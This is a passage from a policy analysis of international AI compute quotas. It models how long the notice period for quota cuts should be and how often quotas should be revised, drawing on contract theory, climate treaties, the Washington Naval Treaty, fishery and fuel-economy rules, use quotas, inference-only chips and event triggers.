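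The lesson doesn't hold when the notice period is shorter than the lead time. Each cut then affects projects under construction, so the cost of a revision, K, includes stranded assets. If that raised K from 0.25 to 1, the best interval would double from 17 months to 34 under a forward schedule and rise from 8 months to 13 under a flat quota.

However, the risk of stranding assets justifies a longer interval only in some cases. If the quota has to fall steadily and the loss is proportional to the size of each cut, many small cuts cause the same total loss as a few large ones, so the interval makes no difference. A longer interval helps when each revision has a fixed cost, or when officials might otherwise make a cut that they later reverse.

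A regulator could also decide against long notice. Under a forward schedule with random errors, giving 39 months' notice has a lower total cost than giving none only if a revision without notice would cost more than 2.7, about 11 times the assumed K. When the trend is uncertain, the threshold rises to about 36 times K. Someone who thinks an overly loose quota could lead to a disaster will choose a high value for a and accept large losses for builders so that cuts can happen faster, while someone more worried about wasted investment will choose the longer notice. The model can't settle that disagreement, but it gives the cost of stranded assets above which long notice is worthwhile.

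### What contract theory says about notice

Economists have studied a similar problem in private contracts. A supplier who invests in equipment for one customer fears that the customer will leave or force the price down afterwards. *Contracting on Time* (2005) analyzes how much protection the supplier needs to invest the right amount when the customer may at some point find a better supplier.

A contract with a fixed end date gives the supplier the right amount of protection only on the day it is signed. If nine months is right in January, the supplier has only eight months left in February and invests too little, unless the parties keep renewing the contract. An open-ended contract that the customer can end with advance notice avoids this, because the supplier is always protected for the length of the notice period. The best notice period is also shorter than the best fixed term, by exactly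 the time the relationship is expected to last. If the best fixed term were seven years and the relationship lasted four years on average, three years' notice would be enough.

A quota fixed for four years has the same defect as the fixed-term contract, because a company that starts building in the last year has almost no certainty about its later quota. Rolling notice avoids this. In the same model, however, too much protection makes the supplier overinvest, because it ignores the chance that the customer will soon have a better option. Likewise, companies given very long notice could build data centers that society would be better off without.

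The comparison is limited because a regulator buys nothing from the builder, and because the contract result holds only if the supplier's investment lowers its own costs enough.

Climate treaties come closer to an international quota. Harstad (2012) found in *Climate Contracts* that countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to expiring. His 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Designing Climate Treaties*, explains that they hold back because investing in green technology would let them cut emissions cheaply, and other countries would then ask them for deeper cuts in the next round. Treaties with very short commitment periods can even leave countries worse off than having no treaty.

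Long notice only partly solves this problem. A state that spends money on moving its chips from training to other work would lose less from later cuts, and annual negotiations would give other states many chances to ask for them. The notice would protect the state's existing quota for a few years, but the investment might last longer.

Harstad proposes that commitments stay in force indefinitely unless all signatories agree to change them. This would work badly for a fixed compute quota, because the quota would become looser every year and any one state could veto a cut. A schedule that keeps following the expected trend until all signatories agree to replace it would give builders similar certainty without that drawback.

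### Raising a quota and cutting it

A cut in a hardware quota can take effect overnight because owners can simply switch chips off. Raising the quota adds no computing capacity until someone installs more chips, unless some are already idle. In the earlier construction example, installing them takes about 18 months if only the chips are missing, and 51 months if the site is empty land that needs a new grid connection.

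Only cuts therefore need notice. The banking rules work the same way. Authorities announce a higher capital buffer in advance because it restricts banks, but they can lower the buffer immediately.

However, an increase is hard to reverse. Once companies have ordered equipment in reliance on it, the regulator must give the full notice period before cutting the quota, so a mistaken increase lasts at least 39 months. The harm from a mistaken cut is brief only if the chips are still installed. It can last about as long as a mistaken increase if owners have sold their chips or canceled their buildings, because they need years to replace them even if the regulator restores the old quota the next day.

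The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends that authorities who lower the countercyclical capital buffer say how long they expect the lower level to last. A regulator who raises a compute quota has even more reason to do this, because companies are unlikely to build a data center if the higher quota might be withdrawn a year after the center opens.

Since increases need no notice, officials might want to promise a low quota years ahead and raise it later. The Capacity Market uses a similar approach, with up to 95 percent of the expected requirement bought in the main auction and the rest a year before delivery. Compute quotas would be harder to set this way because algorithmic progress is much harder to predict four years ahead than electricity demand.

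Suppose officials want no more than a 16 percent chance of having to cut the quota below the promised level. With random errors at σ = 0.5 and 39 months' notice, they could promise only about 40 percent of the quota they expect to set. Builders would have a firm number for only that share, and only those with spare buildings and power could quickly use the rest.

### Whose lead time should govern

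An international quota would apply to states that build at very different speeds. A company with an empty building and turbines available might reach a gigawatt about 16 months after starting work on the site, while one in Northern Virginia could wait seven years for a grid connection alone. To show how much the choice of notice period matters, the table gives the lowest yearly cost for each period, including the cost of revisions, with σ = 0.5 and s = 0.5.

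| Notice period | Set to protect | Yearly cost, random errors only | Yearly cost, uncertain trend | Best interval, uncertain trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nobody | 0.35 | 0.33 | 14 months |
| 16 months | the fastest builders | 0.69 | 1.1 | 9 months |
| 39 months | orders for slow equipment | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 months |
| 87 months | builders with a seven-year grid wait | 2.2 | 14.5 | 4 months |

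If the trend is uncertain, giving enough notice to protect the slowest builder from the day it applies for power makes quotas very inaccurate. With 87 months' notice, a typical quota would be wrong by a factor of about 40, and it's doubtful whether it would limit anything. With 39 months' notice, it would still be wrong by a factor of about 6.

Each state could instead have a notice period that matches its own lead time. But states with long lead times would then keep higher quotas for longer whenever all states had to cut. If all quotas fell by 12 percent a year, a state with 87 months' notice would always be four years behind one with 39 months in making the cuts, and would hold two thirds more capacity than if both had the same notice. States would also have an incentive to report long lead times.

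A better choice is a single notice period for all builders that starts from the first very large order. A longer grid queue doesn't change the 39 months, so most of the difference between slow and fast grid connections no longer matters. The fastest builders would get more notice than they need, which would make the quota less accurate.

Quota increases raise the opposite problem, because fast builders can use them first. A company with on-site power and an existing building would be running a gigawatt about 22 months after deciding to build, compared with 51 months for one that waits four years for the grid. If the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, it could set a common start date that slower builders can meet, and the faster ones would start building later.

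Banking regulators also had to decide whose notice period applies across borders. A foreign bank has to meet the local buffer on the loans it makes in a country. If the local authority gives less than 12 months' notice, the bank's home supervisor should try to match that shorter period, and may never allow more than 12 months. The equivalent for a compute quota would be to base the notice period on the data center's location, with a common maximum. Otherwise a company might transfer ownership of its chips to whichever state had the longest notice period. The comparison is imperfect because raising capital depends much less on local construction than adding compute does.

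A regulator would also have to update the notice period as delivery and construction times change. The Capacity Market's designers chose four years with gas-fired power plants in mind, which is now too long for batteries because they take less time to build, as Argus Media reports. Four years is also too short for new gas plants, because the wait for a turbine has grown to seven or eight years, according to KeyFacts Energy. A developer would have to commit to a turbine about three years before the auction without knowing whether it would win a contract, and KeyFacts Energy found no evidence that anyone does this. Transformer and turbine delivery times could also change under a compute quota.

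### How expected revisions affect firms today

In the model so far, firms do nothing until a new quota takes effect. In reality, they try to guess the next revision and adjust early. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, worked out when this helps. They compared pollution permits, which limit the quantity of emissions, with a tax, which sets a price. Firms in their model can save unused permits for later (banking) or use future permits early (borrowing).

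The model has two periods. The government sets the number of permits for the first period before anyone knows the true costs and benefits of cutting pollution. Firms and the government then learn these costs and benefits, but the government is too slow to change anything before the second period. Firms know how the government will react, and they spread their permits over both periods to minimize their costs.

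The same mechanism could work for a use quota that limits training operations. Suppose, ignoring algorithmic progress, that the quota for the first year is 100 units, and early in that year everyone learns that 80 a year would be right. The regulator can't change the first year's quota, so it announces 60 for the second. Firms then have 160 units in total, and if their costs are the same in both years, they use 80 in each. The regulator gets the right quantity in the first year by changing only the second year's quota. Pizer and Prest prove that permits can achieve the best outcome in every period this way. A tax can't, because firms pay the current rate until the government changes it.

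This requires revisions to follow real changes in costs and benefits. If firms instead expect lobbying to raise the second year's quota to 140, they use 120 units in the first year, 40 more than they should, even though the regulator has not yet set a wrong quota.

Pizer and Prest call such influences political noise, and find that the choice depends on two variances. A tax does better than permits when

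σ²(noise) > σ²(benefits) + (b/c)² × σ²(costs)

Here b is how steeply the benefit of another unit of pollution reduction falls as reductions grow, and c is how steeply the cost of another unit rises. The left side is the variance of the political influences on a revision, and the right side measures the useful information in that revision.

The US market for sulfur dioxide permits had both kinds of revision. The permit price rose from 2004 because firms expected a stricter rule in 2010, and the government had good evidence that the rule would benefit health. The price fell from 2006 as the environmental agency reconsidered the rule and a court later struck it down. It reached zero well before any new limit would have applied. Pizer and Prest leave open whether the useful information outweighed the noise over the whole period.

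They also estimate the cost of updating policy rarely. For climate change, without political noise, a tax set a year in advance loses $175 million a year compared with permits that firms can bank and borrow. If governments update only every five years, the loss is $2.4 billion per period, or about $0.5 billion a year. If they update every 20 years, it is $25.5 billion per period, or about $1.3 billion a year. The yearly loss grows with the interval because random errors accumulate between revisions, as they do under a forward schedule. These figures leave out the cost of making a revision, so they can't be used to find the best interval.

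In the compute quota model, political noise doesn't by itself justify fewer revisions. If each revision adds an independent error with variance ν², the yearly loss rises by aν² regardless of the interval between revisions. Fewer revisions help if errors build up from one decision to the next, or if a fluctuating quota leaves builders with stranded assets.

Firms may also guess wrong about future revisions. In the published version of their paper, Pizer and Prest (2020) add that a tax can again be the better choice in that case. Compute firms would have no earlier revisions to learn from, so a regulator should expect poor guesses in the first years and publish the rule it intends to follow when revising quotas.

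### If firms can't save or borrow quota

A hardware quota doesn't fit the permit model. It limits how many chips a firm owns at any time, so a firm that owned too few in 2028 can't make up for it in 2029 without exceeding that year's limit. Because firms can't move quota between years, an expected revision no longer corrects the current quantity, and the first year's quota stays at 100 even when everyone knows that 80 would be right.

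The choice between a quota and a charge then depends on a rule Martin Weitzman published in 1974. Compared with firms' costs, if the harm from an extra unit rises steeply as the total grows, a quota is better, and if it rises slowly, a charge is better. People who think AI becomes dangerous above some level of compute should therefore prefer a quota, though nobody knows where that level is.

A use quota could allow banking, which lets firms save unused operations for later, but saved operations gain value as algorithms improve. At g = 3, an operation saved for a year achieves as much as three did before, so the regulator would have to let firms carry over only a third of what they save. Pizer and Prest include trading ratios of this kind in their model and note that the stricter sulfur rule would have halved the value of permits carried into 2010. With compute, the right ratio depends on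 g, so a wrong estimate of g would either penalize or reward saving.

Borrowing is harder to defend. A firm that borrows from next year's quota can train a more capable model now, and cutting its quota later doesn't remove the model. If the quota is meant to delay such models, the regulator should probably forbid borrowing, though this would lose part of the benefit Pizer and Prest describe.

Even banking helps only if officials revise the quota often enough. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, considered a regulator who sets policy for a cycle of perhaps five to ten years and can't change it midway, while firms know their costs for the whole cycle from the start. In that case, either a fixed tax or a fixed quantity always does better than permits that firms can bank and borrow. But he leaves out durable capital, which makes up most of a data center.

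Because chips and data centers last for years, a hardware quota creates some of the link between years that permits would provide. A builder who expects a lower quota in 2031 will order fewer chips in 2029, whether or not it can save permits. Expected revisions and political noise therefore both influence what companies build, but an expected revision can't correct the capacity that is already running.

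## Rules that protect projects under way, and how earlier quota systems used them

Older quota systems combined notice periods with other rules that protect projects under way. Five kinds of rule could apply to compute:

- building construction time into the limit
- publishing limits years ahead
- giving longer notice of stricter limits than of looser ones
- capping the size of a single change
- exempting projects that have reached a certain stage

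All five come from fields where the thing being limited changed slowly. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm every year, but an H100-equivalent may achieve several times as much after a year of improvements in algorithms.

### Construction time in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships, mainly battleships, of five powers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of replacement ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion but, to allow for construction time, could start building the successor after 17 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

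A navy could keep the old ship in service until the new one was ready. It then had six months to disarm the old ship and 18 months to scrap it. If construction ran late, the navy had to start disarming the old ship within four years of laying the new ship's keel, so it couldn't keep both ships by building slowly.

The American, British and Japanese navies never used this replacement schedule. The 1922 Washington treaty banned new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with a few exceptions. In April 1930, almost 19 months before the ban was due to end, the powers agreed not to start the replacements planned for 1931 through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Only France and Italy could still build the ships that the 1922 treaty had let them start in 1927 and 1929. The Washington treaty ended in December 1936, and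 the next agreement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, treated capital ships as over-age only after 26 years. An American, British or Japanese shipyard that had planned around the original dates would not have received the orders it expected.

A hardware quota needs a similar allowance if it counts chips on order as well as chips in operation. In the construction example, the company orders its chips 18 months before they go into operation. With that lead time, an owner that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would always have chips on order equal to about 30 percent of its operating capacity. If those orders counted, it could run only 77 percent of its quota. A better rule would count only operating chips and allow a short overlap while new racks replace old ones. The overlap should end on a fixed date even if the new building is late.

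The treaty also provided for a conference on technical change as soon as possible after eight years in force, which meant after August 1931. That interval would be far too long for compute. Effective compute under a fixed quota grows 6,561-fold in eight years if g is 3, and 26-fold even if g is only 1.5.

The drafters were more flexible about aircraft carriers, which were then a new technology. They classed every carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921 as experimental, and navies could replace these carriers at any age within the total tonnage limit. Compute owners would need the same freedom to replace chips early. A quota measured in H100-equivalents can safely allow this, because a faster chip uses up more of the quota.

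### Forward schedules in climate policy

Britain must set its carbon budgets, which are five-year caps on its emissions, at least 11 and a half years in advance. Section 4 of the Climate Change Act 2008 (*Carbon budgets*) requires the government to set each one by June 30 of the twelfth year before it begins. The government set the budget for 2023–2027 in June 2011, according to the National Audit Office. By July 13, 2026, it had also set the budget for 2038–2042, according to its guidance page *Carbon budgets* (2016).

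The schedule began with less notice. The first three budgets became law together in May 2009, more than a year after the first one had started. A compute agreement could also start with several years of quotas published at once, then add a new year at each revision.

But a schedule as long as Britain's would be of little use for compute. If officials assumed that g was 2.5 and it turned out to be 3, after 11.5 years the quota would allow eight times as much effective compute as they intended.

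Copying the five-year total would also lead companies to save most of their training allowance for the end, because at g = 3 an operation in the fifth year achieves as much as 81 in the first. Annual allowances avoid this problem.

Although the carbon budgets are set long in advance, they give companies limited certainty, because the act places the duty on a government minister and doesn't give any power station a right to emit. An international compute quota would leave companies with the same uncertainty if it limited only each state's total. A company would know its country's quota for 2031 but not its own share. To give companies the same notice, the state would have to divide up its quota just as far ahead.

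The EU's emissions trading system creates allowances that companies hold. Its total cap falls every year by a fixed number of tons, set as a percentage of an earlier baseline. This percentage is called the linear reduction factor. The reductions continue unless legislators change them.

EU legislators have twice raised the factor that sets how fast the emissions cap falls each year, with very different amounts of notice. The factor was 1.74 percent from 2013. A 2018 law raised it to 2.2 percent from 2021, almost three years later. In May 2023 the EU raised it again, to 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028, so companies had less than eight months' notice of the increase to 4.3 percent. A builder can use a published formula to predict future limits if legislators leave it unchanged, but the formula protects a project only if the law also limits how soon a new one can apply.

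A compute schedule should also fall by a percentage of the current quota instead of a fixed amount, because algorithmic gains compound. Cutting a quota of two million H100-equivalents by 4.3 percent of the starting level every year would leave 1.66 million after four years. Cutting it by 12 percent of the current level every year, which would roughly halve recent capability growth, would leave 1.2 million.

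### Longer notice for stricter limits

US fuel economy law protects carmakers mainly from stricter standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the government must announce an amendment that tightens a standard at least 18 months before the model year it applies to. The law sets no such deadline for loosening an existing standard.

The government has used that freedom. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which changed the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Some of the cars it covers had been on the road for about five years. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports that the rule lowered the expected fleet average for 2031 from 49.3 to 34.9 miles per gallon. The rule also changes how NHTSA classifies vehicles, but the agency delayed that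 change from 2028 to 2030 to give manufacturers time to plan.

Loosening a rule without notice can still hurt companies that prepared for the stricter version. A carmaker that paid to develop efficient cars loses part of its advantage over one that waited. In NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026), the economist Sue Helper says that looser standards would give American companies less practice making the cars they will later need to sell. NPR adds that a future administration could change the rules again.

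Similarly, if a regulator suddenly raised a compute quota, companies that had kept their excess chips idle would have an advantage over those that had sold theirs to comply. Starting the increase a few months after the decision would reduce that advantage without delaying new construction, which takes longer than that.

The 18 months' notice for cuts happens to match the time from chip order to opening in the construction example, so a company would know its opening-day quota when it placed its largest order. But if the regulator announced a cut three months after that order, the cut would take effect only three months after the opening, and the company would have almost no time to recover the cost of some of the chips.

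Congress requires standards for heavy trucks to provide at least four full model years of lead time and three of stability. The lead time lets manufacturers develop trucks that meet a new standard, and the stability gives them time to sell those trucks before the standard changes again.

The equivalent for a data center might be 39 months of lead time and three years of stability, since three years is the shorter estimate of how long chips stay useful. The total is six and a quarter years. At g = 3, effective compute would grow 27-fold during the stable years. A regulator could reasonably promise an owner three years of operating its chips, but not three years of unrestricted training.

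### Limits on the size of one change

Several EU fishery plans have limited how much a catch quota can change from one year to the next. The 2007 plan for North Sea plaice and sole set the limit at 15 percent in either direction, and the 2008 plan for cod set it at 20 percent. The plaice and sole plan allowed larger cuts if scientists found that a stock could no longer reproduce properly.

Governments still made large cuts when a stock did badly. In 2018, a new North Sea plan replaced both earlier plans and treated limits on yearly changes more flexibly. For 2020, the EU and Norway halved the North Sea cod quota because the stock had shrunk. Fishing companies had some protection from ordinary revisions but little from a serious, unexpected decline in a stock.

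One advantage of a 15 percent limit for a compute quota is that owners could eventually make a cut of that size by retiring old chips on their normal schedule, even if chips last six years. The stock would first need an even mix of ages, and today's chips are too young.

The limit would also prevent a regulator from keeping up with fast algorithmic progress. With a maximum cut of 20 percent a year and g = 3, effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year. Even if algorithms stopped improving, a regulator who discovered that the quota was twice as high as it should be would need about three years to correct it.

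If an agreement includes such a limit, it should apply to the total change in a year, because two 20 percent cuts reduce the quota by 36 percent. Equal percentage cuts and increases also don't cancel out. After the quota has fallen by half, increases of 20 percent a year take almost four years to restore it.

### Exemptions for projects past a milestone

An exemption lets a company finish a project under the old rules if the project has reached a certain stage. The Washington treaty mostly did not allow this. It required the three largest navies to scrap every capital ship "built or building" that it did not list by name. But the United States could finish two ships of the West Virginia class, and Britain could complete alterations to the armor of the *Renown* that it had begun and then suspended.

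The exemption for the two American ships required the United States to scrap two older ships, the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*, once the new ones were complete. The fleet still grew from 500,650 to 525,850 tons, but without the scrapping it would have reached 565,850. A regulator could likewise require a company that finishes an exempt data center to retire some of its older chips.

Without such an offset, an exemption weakens the cut or makes someone else bear it. Suppose a state runs 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is building another million, and has a future quota of 2.5 million to cover both. A 30 percent cut would reduce that quota to 1.75 million. If the new million is exempt, the state has to halve its existing capacity to meet the lower quota, unless it is allowed to keep all 2.5 million, in which case the cut has no effect.

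The regulator also has to choose the milestone. The table compares four, using the $47 billion campus that opens in month 51.

| Milestone | When | Committed by then | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | month 6 | $0.5 billion | permits for sites that nobody will build |
| Power contract | depends on the utility | varies | speculative requests for power |
| Chip order | month 33 | $44.4 billion | orders that the buyer can cancel |
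| First operation of the whole campus | month 51 | $47 billion | a few racks switched on early |

Permits are easy to check but cost too little, since a company would have spent only about 1 percent of the project's cost by month 6. Permits are also a problem in an international agreement, because a state that wants a larger quota controls how many permits its officials issue.

A power request is even weaker evidence. If all the power that large users had requested in Texas by April 2026 went to AI data centers, it could supply roughly 410 million H100-equivalents, about 200 times the two-million quota used in the examples. A signed contract to pay for power even if the company doesn't use it would be better evidence, but contracts differ so much between countries that a common definition would be hard to write.

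The chip order is probably the best single milestone. It comes just as the buyer's possible loss becomes very large, and an inspector can check its records against those of a handful of chip suppliers. Only the part of the order that the buyer can't cancel should count, since some supply agreements allow changes until the order is firm. The buyer should also have to show that it has a building and power for the same chips, because otherwise it could order far more than it can install.

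Starting the exemption when a project first operates would exclude projects that exist only on paper, but it would give builders no protection during construction, when they most need it. It would also be unclear how much of a campus the exemption covers. At Abilene, the first building was running more than a year before the site was due to reach a gigawatt. Treating each building separately, as Nvidia's rent guarantees in Ohio do, would solve this.

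A recent US export rule uses existing operation as its milestone. Since November 19, 2026, operators of some overseas data centers have needed a US license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that some operators already providing these services have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain permission to continue. Because the government decides case by case, an operator would find it hard to borrow money on the expectation of approval.

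Every exemption needs a cut-off date, preferably before the quota cut becomes public, because companies will otherwise hurry to reach the milestone. The naval treaty's special rule for carriers covered those that existed or were under construction on November 12, 1921, the day the conference opened and almost three months before the powers signed. The exemption should also expire, perhaps two years after the chip order, which would leave about six months for delays.

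### How slowly the older limits changed

The next table compares the yearly changes in these systems with two possible compute quotas.

| System | Typical or maximum yearly change |
|---|---|
| Washington treaty, total replacement tonnage | none |
| UK carbon budgets, from the third to the fourth | 5% cut |
| EU emissions cap, 2024 to 2027 | cut by 4.3% of the baseline |
| US fuel economy standards of 2024 | 2% stricter |
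| EU plan for plaice and sole | at most 15% either way |
| Compute quota that halves recent capability growth | 12% cut |
| Compute quota that holds effective compute constant at g = 3 | 67% cut |

A power station can keep operating under a cap that falls by 5 percent a year, because it earns money for decades and old plants close in the meantime. The older rules could still work with the 12 percent cut, at least after the chips in use have an even mix of ages.

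When the quota is cut by 67 percent, rules that protect projects under way mostly fail. A forward schedule still saves companies money, because they know in advance not to build. But a 15 percent limit on changes would cancel most of the cut, and exempting chips for their whole life would leave them running under a quota meant for much weaker algorithms. For cuts this fast, protecting the hardware makes sense only if a separate rule limits what the owner may do with it.

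### Cutting permitted use instead of hardware

The naval treaty contains an early example of changing an asset's use. To save money, it let each power convert two ships, finished or unfinished, into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which preserved much of what had been spent on them. But carriers later proved more powerful than the battleships that the treaty was mainly about. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

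For compute, the usual proposal is to restrict training while letting companies serve customers with existing models. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring US companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. During a temporary pause, companies would have to either use their compute for customers or leave it idle.

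In September 2026, a SemiAnalysis analyst told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in training wouldn't slow the industry's growth much, because customers could keep using current models (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Investors seemed less confident. Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent and AMD's fell 4 percent on the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace.

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the company used 19 percent of its compute to serve customers before the limit. Requiring at least 70 percent to go to customers would give it 3.7 times as much to sell. If every large company did this at once, prices would probably fall, and a data center financed on today's prices could still run into financial trouble.

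Companies could also use the permitted work to improve their next models. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an outside firm that uses a rented model to generate training data and sells the data back. They would forbid companies from buying such data and from training on their customers' conversations, and they would give auditors extensive access inside the companies. Even then, a company might produce a large stock of data just before the limit begins.

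Serving a model and making it more capable also overlap more than they used to. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reasoning during use weakens rules that target the scale of pretraining. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, describes a loop in which reasoning models write good training data, and that data improves the base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. A use quota can interrupt the loop by forbidding the training step, but it can't prevent customers from getting better answers by running the same model for longer.

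Whether inference is safe to permit also depends on which models already exist. *The Closing Window* would allow it for current systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". If companies created catastrophically dangerous systems, inspectors would have to check what inference people were running, even on small clusters. The paper concludes that preventing the training of such models would be far cheaper. A regulator who relies on cutting compute use therefore has to do so before a dangerous model exists.

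Scher and colleagues would also allow inference on existing models, but would require monitoring of all but the smallest clusters. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. Until those mechanisms worked, inspectors would need new instructions each time the permitted uses changed.

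A use quota also leaves the hardware available for training if the agreement ends. Suppose a company normally spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities R&D, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and the limit reduces this to 5 percent. Ending the limit would let the company increase that work almost 13-fold without buying more chips. If its stock of chips had doubled each year for two years while the limit was in force, the increase would be about 51-fold.

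*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what happens when compute keeps growing during a pause. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.03 to the measure of accumulated risk while the company waits, but then reduces it by 0.20 because the company catches up faster and spends less time with risky models. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total. This assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the rapid catch-up could add risk even after an early pause.

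The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast AI progress once the agreement ends. A regulator that relaxes a use quota should therefore raise it in steps, and may still need a hardware quota to limit how much capacity can return to training.

### The proposal for inference-only chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would gradually phase out their existing training chips. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

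The new chips would lack or restrict certain operations that training needs. Designers could also make them run only approved models, Holliday told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). An extreme version builds one model's structure and weights (its learned numbers) directly into the circuit. The English version of the three researchers' article, in Mint, says such chips already exist but aren't very attractive because companies replace their best models so often. A pause would make them more attractive.

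The proposal relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Koopmanschap and Barten also think halting production of new chips is feasible, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers would have to stop.

Inference-only chips would appeal to data center builders because a regulator could restrict training without reducing the number of these chips they may own. Builders could then plan an inference data center without knowing future training quotas. Fabs could also keep working, though they would need new chip designs. TSMC's customers now start working with it two to three years ahead, so large deliveries of inference-only chips might take about that long.

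Existing chips would remain a problem for much longer. If replacements arrive after two to three years and the last ordinary chips take another three to six years to wear out, training-capable chips would stay in use for five to nine years of a ten-year pause. Owners could retire them sooner, but at a cost. Fithian acknowledges that existing chips need controls in the meantime and that the verification tools are still being developed. Mint's article adds that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of those chips.

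Algorithmic progress is an even greater threat to a pause this long. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A training run that size would be hard to hide. At g = 3, someone could train an equivalent model with about 1,200 of the same chips after four years and with two after ten. At g = 1.5, it would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years. So a ten-year pause probably needs algorithmic progress to slow sharply, either because research is restricted or because researchers have less compute.

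The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want a pause and can each verify that the other is complying. Holliday says the hardest part may be political will. The three researchers warn that today's leading developers could become monopolies, because nobody could train a competing model. They suggest scientific preserves under international control, where scientists could use training-capable chips for work they declare openly.

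Special chips would also make the quota harder to revise upward. If a regulator decided after three years that more training was safe, companies couldn't convert their inference-only chips. They would have to order training-capable ones, and fabs would have to switch production back. Chips with one model built in would lose much of their value as soon as a better model was allowed, so their owners would want long notice of an increase, which an ordinary hardware quota doesn't require.

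## Changing a quota between scheduled revisions

A trigger is a measurable event, agreed beforehand, that starts an unscheduled revision. In the quota model described earlier, replacing scheduled revisions with an ideal trigger would lower the yearly cost by 42 percent if changes took effect immediately, but by only 13 percent if they required 39 months' notice.

### When a trigger does better than a calendar

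A fixed interval is the best choice only if the quota goes out of date at a steady rate. If g were always exactly 3, a flat quota would always be too loose by a factor of 2.1 after eight months. A trigger set at 2.1 would then fire on the day of the scheduled revision, so no measurement would be needed.

Progress hasn't been that steady. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models improved at predicting text much faster in 2026, mainly because of earlier investment in research and compute.

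Forecasters have a similar problem when they decide how often to replace the type of model behind a sales forecast. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, derives a rule for it. The forecaster should replace the model when

q × n × b > c

Here q is the probability that the model is wrong enough to matter, n is the number of future periods it would affect, b is the loss that replacing the model would avoid in each period, and c is the cost of replacing it. If evidence against every model builds up at the same known rate, the rule gives a fixed schedule.

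Katz tested this on 47,982 monthly data series. A simple alarm based on recent forecast errors was no better than searching for a new model equally often on a fixed schedule. A more elaborate alarm beat the fixed schedule by 0.4 percent for forecasts 18 months ahead. The gains were small because replacing the model made little difference on these series.

A compute quota can be wrong by much more than that, so good timing should matter more. The table uses the quota model with random errors and a forward schedule. The trigger fires when the quota is wrong by a factor of 2.2.

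| Rule | Average time between revisions | Yearly cost, no notice | Yearly cost, 39 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best calendar | 17 months | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Calendar that revises as rarely as the trigger | 29 months | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Ideal trigger | 29 months | 0.20 | 1.02 |

These are the most a trigger could save, because the model assumes that officials can measure the error continuously, exactly and for free.

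Katz also found that the result depends on how the new model is chosen after the alarm. When he used a criterion that penalizes complexity, the elaborate alarm did better than a fixed schedule at all five forecast horizons. When he took the model that had just done best in a test on recent data, the nearest forecasts got worse, though the distant ones improved most. A regulator must likewise choose how to set a new quota after an alarm, and shouldn't base it only on the measurement that set off the alarm.

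### A fivefold jump in month 14

Suppose a regulator revises the quota every 17 months and changes take effect at once. The quota is right until month 14, when a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a fifth. The quota is now five times too loose, which is a log error of 1.61. With a = 1, the loss is 1.61², or 2.59, per year.

Revising the quota adds K = 0.25 to the total loss, which is as much as leaving it unchanged adds in 0.25/2.59 of a year, or about five weeks. An early revision therefore reduces the total loss if more than five weeks remain before the next scheduled revision. Here three months remain, and waiting would add 0.65, so revising early reduces the loss by 0.40.

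Officials first have to notice the jump, though. If they need two months to confirm it, only one month is left before the scheduled revision in month 17, and they should wait for it. This assumes that the scheduled revision goes ahead even if they revise early. If the early revision replaces it and restarts the calendar, revising early is worthwhile even with a few days left, because the officials are only bringing forward a revision they were about to make anyway.

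With three years' notice, revising early still saves 0.40, but that is only a small part of a much larger loss:

| Response | New limit applies from | Loss from the jump, plus the cost of any early revision |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for month 17, no notice | month 17 | 0.65 |
| Revise in month 14, no notice | month 14 | 0.25 |
| Wait for month 17, three years' notice | month 53 | 8.4 |
| Revise in month 14, three years' notice | month 50 | 8.0 |
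| Cut permitted use in month 14, hardware later | month 14 | 0.25 |

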